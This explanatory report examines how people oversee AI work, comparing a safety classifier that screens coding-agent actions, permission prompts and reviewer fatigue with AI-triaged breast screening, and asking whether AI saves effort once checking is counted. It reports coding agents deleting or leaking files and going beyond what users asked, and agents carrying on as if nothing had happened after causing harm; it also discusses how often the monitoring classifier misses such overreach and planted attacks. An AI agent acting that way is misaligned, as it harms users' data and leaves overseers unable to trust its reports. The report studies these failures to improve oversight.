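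Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and an AI model graded them for harm. Serious harm, such as deleting records from a live database, counted if the user hadn't explicitly asked for the action. It appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

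This comparison is much weaker than the one with planted commands. Developers chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work. The percentages also leave out how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the software flags 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one.

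### Why people stop reading permission prompts

A permission prompt usually shows an agent's proposed command, but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main explanations for 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or were able to. For example, a request to build a program looks routine but doesn't show which files the build will read or change. A developer who studied the request carefully might still learn nothing useful, so reading it is a poor use of their time.

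In 68% of the cases where the reports describe how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Among users whose reaction is known, most noticed the damage at once, but 10% discovered it later and 8% never did. People seldom post about sessions that go well, so these reports can't show how common such harm is. They do show that neither the prompt nor the agent's own account of its work is enough to judge an action by.

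For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs, and were unsure what happened out of view. They looked more closely when a task was important or an action was risky, and less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time.

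Participants were generally comfortable with low-risk actions of limited scope but much less willing to allow destructive actions or access to sensitive data. Yet most of the testers in the other study approved a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different people, but the contrast suggests that the testers missed the danger rather than accepted it. It is also a reason not to rely on what people say about their own reviewing.

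Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequential actions easier to review and showing whether an action can be undone. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If a tired developer approves something 200 times, a rule to "always allow" it would be based on inattention. They also recommend letting people reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, or the reverse, because a simple "no" doesn't show which they meant.

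### Rules written in advance, and prompts that show effects

If reviewing each action is tiring, people could write rules in advance about which consequences they will accept. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Yan tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some participants had to approve each action themselves, some had an AI model review the actions, and others wrote their own rules. The written rules blocked less overreach (actions that went beyond what the user wanted) than either other method. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions during the day.

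People struggle to write rules for situations they haven't imagined. Writing rules also takes skill and practice, like writing a contract, and a single simulated day gives people little chance to improve theirs. Despite this result, rules written by specialists and tested on past cases could still work, and that approach is closer to how companies set up a classifier.

Another approach is to show people the effects of an action instead of the command. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that records what each command changes and holds the changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can also inspect the record and undo its own mistakes. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the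 system needed fewer user decisions than the usual arrangement and matched its 99% success rate.

This design gives the reviewer something worth reading and moves most of the review to the end of the work, when the reviewer can see what happened instead of having to predict it. But they still have to notice the problem among many harmless changes. Holding changes back also can't undo a leak, such as a stolen password, so the system still asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

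Reviewing only at the end has another drawback: an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, also summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming work at a few points during the task to confirming it once at the end. As with cognitive forcing, we can't tell from people's preferences whether they catch more errors.

### Who decides the flagged cases

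The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user intended, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. The user could easily have said whether they had agreed, but the software did not prompt them.

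Anthropic calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice may be consistent with the testers' poor results, because a person who checks two important changes a day may do much better than one who clicks through a hundred routine prompts. But the study didn't test careful review of a few selected actions.

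Results depend heavily on who decides the flagged cases. The next table uses a hypothetical set of 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The classifier stops 89% of the dangerous ones and flags 0.4% of the rest.

| Arrangement | Decisions for a person | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Person reviews every action | 10,000 | 8.6 |
| Classifier's blocks are final | 0 | 1.1 |
| Person decides flagged actions, as carelessly as the testers | 49 | 8.7 |
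| Person decides flagged actions and stops 90% of the dangerous ones | 49 | 2.0 |

A classifier that flags actions for review helps only if people check those actions before approving them. Selection makes their job easier, because about one in five or six flagged actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. People who know this have good reason to read each request. But no experiment has yet measured how well developers judge actions that a classifier has flagged.

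Selective review therefore needs evidence about the reviewer as well as the selection. Breast screening is one of the few fields that has both.

### Routing mammograms in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Two readings find more cancers than one, but many countries are short of radiologists, and nearly all mammograms are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could choose which mammograms need a second reader.

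Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they first read the images without the marks. For the highest 1% of scores, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

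In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, which shows how well the score sorted the examinations.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

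The top group contained about 7% of the examinations and 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists reading that group saw a cancer in about one in 14 examinations, compared with one in 200 under standard screening. Selection therefore partly removes the problem of watching for something very rare.

The radiologists also didn't always follow the software. They recalled only 189 of the women from the 490 examinations with the highest scores, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling everyone in that group would have sent up to 301 more women for further tests and sharply raised the false alarm rate.

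### Less reading and more cancers found

The next table gives the results for the whole trial. The reading and detection figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the missed-cancer figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

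| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

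Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the patient, so a rise in detection doesn't prove that screening has become safer. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers and colleagues found a rate 12% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result meets that standard. It doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Allegretto suggests that it does in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

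Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so may be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or would never have caused symptoms, and some of the difference may be due to chance. This difference partly explains the AI group's higher sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found. Results from the next screening round would help distinguish between these explanations.

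The trial can't separate the effect of choosing which examinations get two readers from the effect of showing radiologists the score and marks. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more alert when scores were high. The additional detection may be due as much to this influence as to which examinations got two readers. All the readings also took place at one Swedish centre with one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

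### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, including the 56.7% that the AI software tagged as normal. The software also classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist using the software cleared one of those, a "safety net" displayed a warning, marked the area and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor a warning.

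The safety net resembles a permission prompt that appears only when there is a serious reason for it. At least one radiologist used the software to read the examinations of 260,739 women, and it produced a warning for 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every eleven warnings, in women whose examinations the radiologist had been about to clear. The software's influence on the other women's examinations was also limited, because warnings came only after radiologists had made their own judgement.

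With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women after statistical adjustment, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women for further tests in both groups.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because radiologists chose when to use the software, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some used the software for examinations tagged normal and switched to another viewer for the difficult ones. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers had to adjust their analysis. Before the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software. The study has no results yet on interval cancers, so some of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected may have been for cancers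 that nobody has found.

Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth inside the milk ducts that may never spread. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that some women may therefore receive treatment they don't need.

### How much could go unread

At least one person read every examination in both studies. MASAI removed second readings and PRAIM redirected readers' attention, so neither directly tests the kind of selective review in which the AI alone decides most cases.

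Both studies do give an idea of how many cancers might be missed if radiologists left some examinations unread. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 Swedish examinations with scores of 1 to 7. Leaving those unread would have cut the AI group's readings from about 46,000 to about 16,000 and missed 2.5% of the cancers that screening found. In Germany, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the tagged examinations, and the increase in detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

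These calculations may be too optimistic. Radiologists knew that the software had rated the examinations low-risk, so they may have looked less carefully and missed cancers. According to earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 45% of interval cancers had received the top score at the previous screening. The rest were in the group that gets one reader. Many of those cancers may have been invisible to both people and software at the time.

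Selective review would also reduce reading time by less than it reduces the number of readings. Radiologists in the German study spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, so removing 56.7% of the readings would save about 43% of the time. The remaining readings would be the slower ones, which is the objection raised earlier to using selective review to reduce strain.

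### When selection is safe

The two settings differ in what happens to a case the software rates as safe, and in whether anyone later finds out if that rating was right.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Breast screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Case that looks safe | Goes ahead without a person | One or two radiologists read it |
| Case that looks risky | Classifier blocks it | Radiologists decide |
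| How mistakes come to light | At once, much later or never | Follow-up tests, or a diagnosis within about two years |
| Evidence on real outcomes | Flagged sessions only | Randomised trial with interval cancers |

The comparison suggests four conditions for selective review. The first is that the risk score has passed a test where it will be used. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an NHS evaluation, found that Google's system did well on past mammograms. When 12 sites ran it on current ones, the scores had shifted and the researchers had to reset the threshold. An unnoticed shift could send too many cases to radiologists or, more dangerously, too few. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the benefit depends on the AI tool and on how a clinic fits it into the process,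 so one clinic's good results don't necessarily carry over to another.

Software updates create a similar risk. The MASAI researchers are storing the trial's mammograms so they can test new versions on cases with known outcomes. A company can also test updates on planted attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier on attacks that Anthropic never saw. After improvements, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

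An organisation also has to find out which decisions were right. A woman recalled after screening has further tests, so radiologists learn within weeks whether they were right to recall her. MASAI's increase in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from this feedback, although chance could also explain the change. Nevada's referees would rarely get such feedback, but their agency could provide some by having a second referee decide a sample of appeals without seeing the draft.

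Feedback on flagged cases won't reveal errors in the cases that the software rates as safe. Cancer registries solve this problem for screening by recording cancers in women everyone had cleared. In the MASAI trial, researchers could also have stopped early if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000, and they watched for a drop in recalls, which might have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

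Most offices have no such registry and would have to rely on random samples of unreviewed cases, which give only limited reassurance when errors are rare. If a company checks 3,000 approved actions and finds none harmful, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about one in 1,000. An agent that takes a million actions could still do serious harm hundreds of times. For actions that can't be undone, a fixed block or a careful human decision is therefore safer than relying on a low average error rate. Anthropic's classifier, for example, is meant never to approve sending code or passwords to outside parties.

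Finally, reviewers need enough practice for their judgement to stay useful. Most of MASAI's radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without the AI, so they kept practising both ways. Routine use wouldn't preserve that mix, and Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software. If skill fades without use, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested but couldn't prove, selective review may work less well in routine use than it did in the trial.

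Stricter selection would reduce radiologists' practice much further. The 16 radiologists averaged about 2,900 readings each for the first 40,000 women in the AI group. If they had read only the examinations with the top score, they would have done about 360 each. They would also have seen few normal images, which might make it harder to judge what is abnormal. Mixing in some randomly chosen low-risk cases would keep them in practice and provide a check on what the software misses.

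## Does AI-assisted work still save effort once checking is counted?

With selective review, people check fewer outputs, but each check still takes time. AI saves effort only if requesting, checking and correcting the work takes less time than doing it without AI. Developers at one software company produced twice as many code changes after the company introduced AI, but their colleagues reviewed them less thoroughly than before. Some of the apparent saving may therefore have come from checking less.

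### The break-even condition

AI saves time on a task if

**time to ask + time to check + (chance of error × time to repair) < time to do the task without AI.**

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes without AI. Asking the AI takes 3 minutes, checking its work takes 10, and repairing a wrong result takes 25. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time, repairs add 10 minutes on average, for a total of 23 minutes. If it is wrong 70% of the time, the total is 30.5 minutes, slightly longer than working without it. In this example, using the AI saves time only if it is wrong less than 68% of the time.

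The same tool can save time on long tasks and waste it on short ones. Nevada's agency expects each review to take at least ten minutes, so the tool can't save time on a ruling that takes ten minutes to write, though it could save a lot on one that takes three hours. The agency might save more time by using the tool only for long rulings rather than for all of them.

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the trial the largest field study of such developers, but the trial used tools from early 2025. METR has since measured large gains in what models can do alone. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks about an hour long.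 Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the same success rate on tasks more than four hours long, even allowing for a later correction. These figures exclude the time people spend asking and checking, so they can't show whether AI now saves developers time.

### Skipping the check

The condition assumes that the person finds every error. The next table shows the results for 100 of the 30-minute tasks when the person misses errors and the AI is wrong 40% of the time. For simplicity, it assumes that people working without AI make no mistakes.

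| Way of working | Hours of work | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 0 |
| With AI, check finds every error | 38.3 | 0 |
| With AI, check finds half the errors | 30 | 20 |
| With AI, no check | 5 | 40 |

A poor check takes as long as a good one, but it seems to save more time because reviewers don't repair errors they haven't noticed. A study that measured only hours would therefore make careless reviewers look more efficient.

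Skipping the check altogether saves 33.3 hours compared with checking properly but leaves 40 errors, so it saves 50 minutes per error. Skipping is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth less than 50 minutes of work. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, skipping the check would save 225 minutes per error. More accurate AI therefore makes it more reasonable to skip checks on minor work, but saving 225 minutes still doesn't justify wrongly refusing someone's benefits.

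### Measured effort and felt effort

Checking takes effort as well as time. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read six short programs, three with Google's Gemini chatbot and three without it. After each program, the students answered four questions about the code without AI. The researchers measured workload by how quickly the students responded to a buzzer.

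The students responded to the signals 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. The gap was 12.7% while they read the code and still 6.9% while they answered the questions, when nobody had access to the chatbot. They also missed about 7% of the signals with AI, compared with 3% without it. But their ratings of workload and difficulty didn't differ significantly, and they scored about 3.2 out of 4 on the questions with or without AI.

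White and colleagues think AI gave the students a second task, because they had to judge the chatbot's explanations as well as understand the code. They suggest that relying on the explanations left students with a weaker grasp of the code, which made the questions harder to answer. About a quarter of the students described reading the explanations instead of the code. White and colleagues acknowledge that students may also have responded more slowly because they were more deeply engaged. The questions were too easy to show whether the extra effort improved understanding.

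The experiment is weaker evidence that people misjudge their own effort. The researchers had 8,048 reaction times but only 120 sets of ratings, so they could detect a much smaller difference in the reaction times than in the ratings. The students gave their ratings after the questions, so each rating may combine reading with AI and answering without it. They also didn't rate the work as significantly easier, although the paper's title describes it as "feeling easier".

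The analysis of reaction times accounted for some students being slower than others, but not for AI affecting some students more than others. This omission can make an average effect look more certain than it is. Using a chatbot on a separate screen may also take more effort than using one built into a programming tool.

The study set minimum and maximum reading times, so it can't show whether AI made the students faster. People's own estimates of time saved may also be unreliable. White and colleagues cite another study in which people predicted that AI would make tasks much faster, but they took just as long with it as without it.

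### Twice as many code changes

He and colleagues followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted developers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

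By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI may not account for the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 46% rise. Some other methods gave smaller estimates, and one wasn't statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

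The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split up their work to meet the target. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the estimate for older repositories is statistically uncertain. The researchers note that this fits the slowdown METR found, which occurred on mature projects.

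The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The next table converts these shares into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests before the target.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
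|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but most of the additional ones went through with a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers' capacity for careful review was fairly fixed. However, some silent approvals may have followed a careful review, because a reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

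AI reviewers covered much of the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. But developers also need to check the AI's comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 89% of developers who responded to AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing checked whether the comments were valid. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many pull requests. Its interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because they already have too many.

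### What the flat rates show

The extra output would be worth little if the code was bad. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the unreviewed code had often broken the product, developers would probably have undone more of it.

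But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the review that controls merging has become less strict. At this volume, even the small fall in the rate means many more unmerged pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the target, 9 went unmerged. After it, there were 310, of which about 46 went unmerged. Someone may have spent time producing and checking each unmerged pull request.

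Reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Many faults stay hidden for months, and developers often fix others with a new change. Reverts also come after the changes they undo, so their share of all changes looks smaller when output is growing quickly. He et al. estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after developers merged an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

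The study also can't show whether AI saves effort after review is counted, because it measured pull requests, not hours. If an author saves 20 minutes and a reviewer spends 15 more, the company saves only five, but the author's output rises as much as if the reviewer had spent no extra time. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. Some of that time was spent waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily work 20% longer.

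### Supervising agents at Anthropic

Anthropic employees spend a growing share of their AI sessions managing AI. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, "meta-work", meaning setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The figures come from the company's own report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

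NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* identifies the report's four authors as two Anthropic economists, an MIT professor and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian. They used internal data and 17 interviews. Session records are better evidence than employees' memories of how they spent their time, but Anthropic sells the product and has unusually skilled and enthusiastic users. Its experience may show what heavy use of agents looks like but is a poor guide to an average office.

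AI may still save more effort than it takes, even though meta-work has risen. If the number of sessions doubled over the period, meta-work sessions would have risen 4.4-fold, but sessions for other work would still have risen by 73%. Some meta-work also reduces later effort, such as building a tool that makes supervision easier.

Business Today also reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so waiting is mainly a problem if it delays useful work or makes people feel they must answer at once. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". These requests could cause workload spikes, which a count of sessions can't measure.

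### The "botsitting" survey

Outside the AI companies, most evidence on checking comes from asking workers. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who mostly work on computers. They said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent 6.4 hours "botsitting", or making AI usable. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.3 of those hours to giving AI missing information, 2.2 to supervising its output and 1.7 to dealing with its mistakes.

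The saving depends on what people had already subtracted when they reported 11 hours. Botsitting took up 37% of their time with AI, which implies that they spent about 17 hours a week with AI in total. They spent another 27%, or 4.7 hours, learning tools and building agents.

| What the 11 hours already allow for | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|
| Both botsitting and learning | 11 |
| Learning but not botsitting | 4.6 |
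| Neither | About 0 |

The same survey is consistent with AI saving more than a quarter of the working week or no time, but Glean assumes that time spent botsitting must be subtracted from the 11 hours. Glean also sells software that gives AI access to a company's information, so it benefits if employers believe that missing information is the problem.

The survey is better evidence that workers send out much AI output unchecked. In it, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI work they couldn't explain, and 12% said they knowingly send out work they believe is wrong. People have little reason to exaggerate this. Glean found more of this behaviour among heavy users, but its measure also counts using unapproved tools, and people who use AI more have more chances to do any of these things.

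### Ways to lower the burden

AI saves the most when its work is easier to check than to produce. If checking in the 30-minute example took 2 minutes instead of 10, AI would save time unless it was wrong every time. A travel itinerary can be easy to check because software can compare it with the budget and the flight list. Nevada's tool could link each citation to the relevant paragraph of the law, which would make a false citation quick to spot. But a link wouldn't reveal that the draft had left out a document, so the referee would still have to read the file. Automated tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

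A second remedy is to limit how much work AI produces. In the example, checking and repairing an output takes 20 minutes on average when the error rate is 40%. Someone with two hours a day for this can handle six outputs. If they receive 12, they must let a queue build up, work longer or check less. A limit of six reduces output, but the extra six would have gone out with little or no checking. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

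The AI can also take over the planning and ask the person only for things it can't supply itself, such as a preference or permission. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that broke a task into steps and asked for input when a decision needed it. Of the 32 participants, half planned trips and half outlined stories. Everyone did one task with this system and a similar one with an ordinary AI assistant.

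Travel plans met 86.7% of the requirements with the new system and 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. In story writing, mental effort fell from 87.9 to 70.6 on a scale from 0 to 150. In travel planning, the reduction wasn't statistically significant, although the paper's introduction claims a lower workload for the kind of task at which AI excels. Each session was limited to 15 minutes and the researchers didn't measure completion time, so the experiment can't show that the system saved time.

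The new system also encouraged people and guided them through each stage, so the benefit may not have come only from asking for specific input. Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance, which could make them less likely to question the result. The design might reduce the 2.3 hours a week that Glean's respondents spent supplying information, because the AI would ask for the missing fact instead of leaving the worker to guess what to provide. The finished plan would still need checking, which software did in the experiment.

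### Whether checking costs will fall

Better models will probably reduce the burden. In the 30-minute example, cutting the error rate from 40% to 10% reduces the average time from 23 minutes to 15.5. Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because employees had stopped paying attention, although the company measured both figures itself.

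Lower error rates reduce the time spent on repairs but not on checking. At a 1% error rate, the task in the example still takes 13.25 minutes, including 10 minutes of checking. To save much more time, people would have to check faster or less often. Someone who checked one output in ten would average about four minutes per task and miss about nine errors in every 1,000 outputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does.

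As models improve, people may also give them harder work. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and estimated, by comparing tasks with freelance job postings, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. If more valuable tasks are harder, the error rate may fall less than tests on a fixed set of tasks suggest, and checking each result may take longer.

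The total burden can rise even if each task needs less attention. At Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but an employee who ran 64% more sessions would intervene as many times in total as before. This could explain why the share of meta-work grew despite this drop.

A company could test whether checking AI work is taking less time by randomly assigning similar tasks to an older model, a newer model or no AI. It would record the time everyone spent on each task, including reviewers and anyone who fixed a fault in the next three months. Independent experts who didn't know how the work was done would judge a sample of the results, and the company would plant errors to measure how many the reviewers caught. If task times had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, detecting a five-minute difference between two groups would take about 250 tasks in each.

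If checking is taking less effort, work of the same quality should take less total time with the newer model, and reviewers should spend less time on each output while catching the same share of planted errors. If they spend less time but catch fewer of those errors, at least some of the time saved comes from weaker checking. The company should then repeat the test on the harder tasks that staff have started giving to the newer model, because a saving on last year's work may not carry over.
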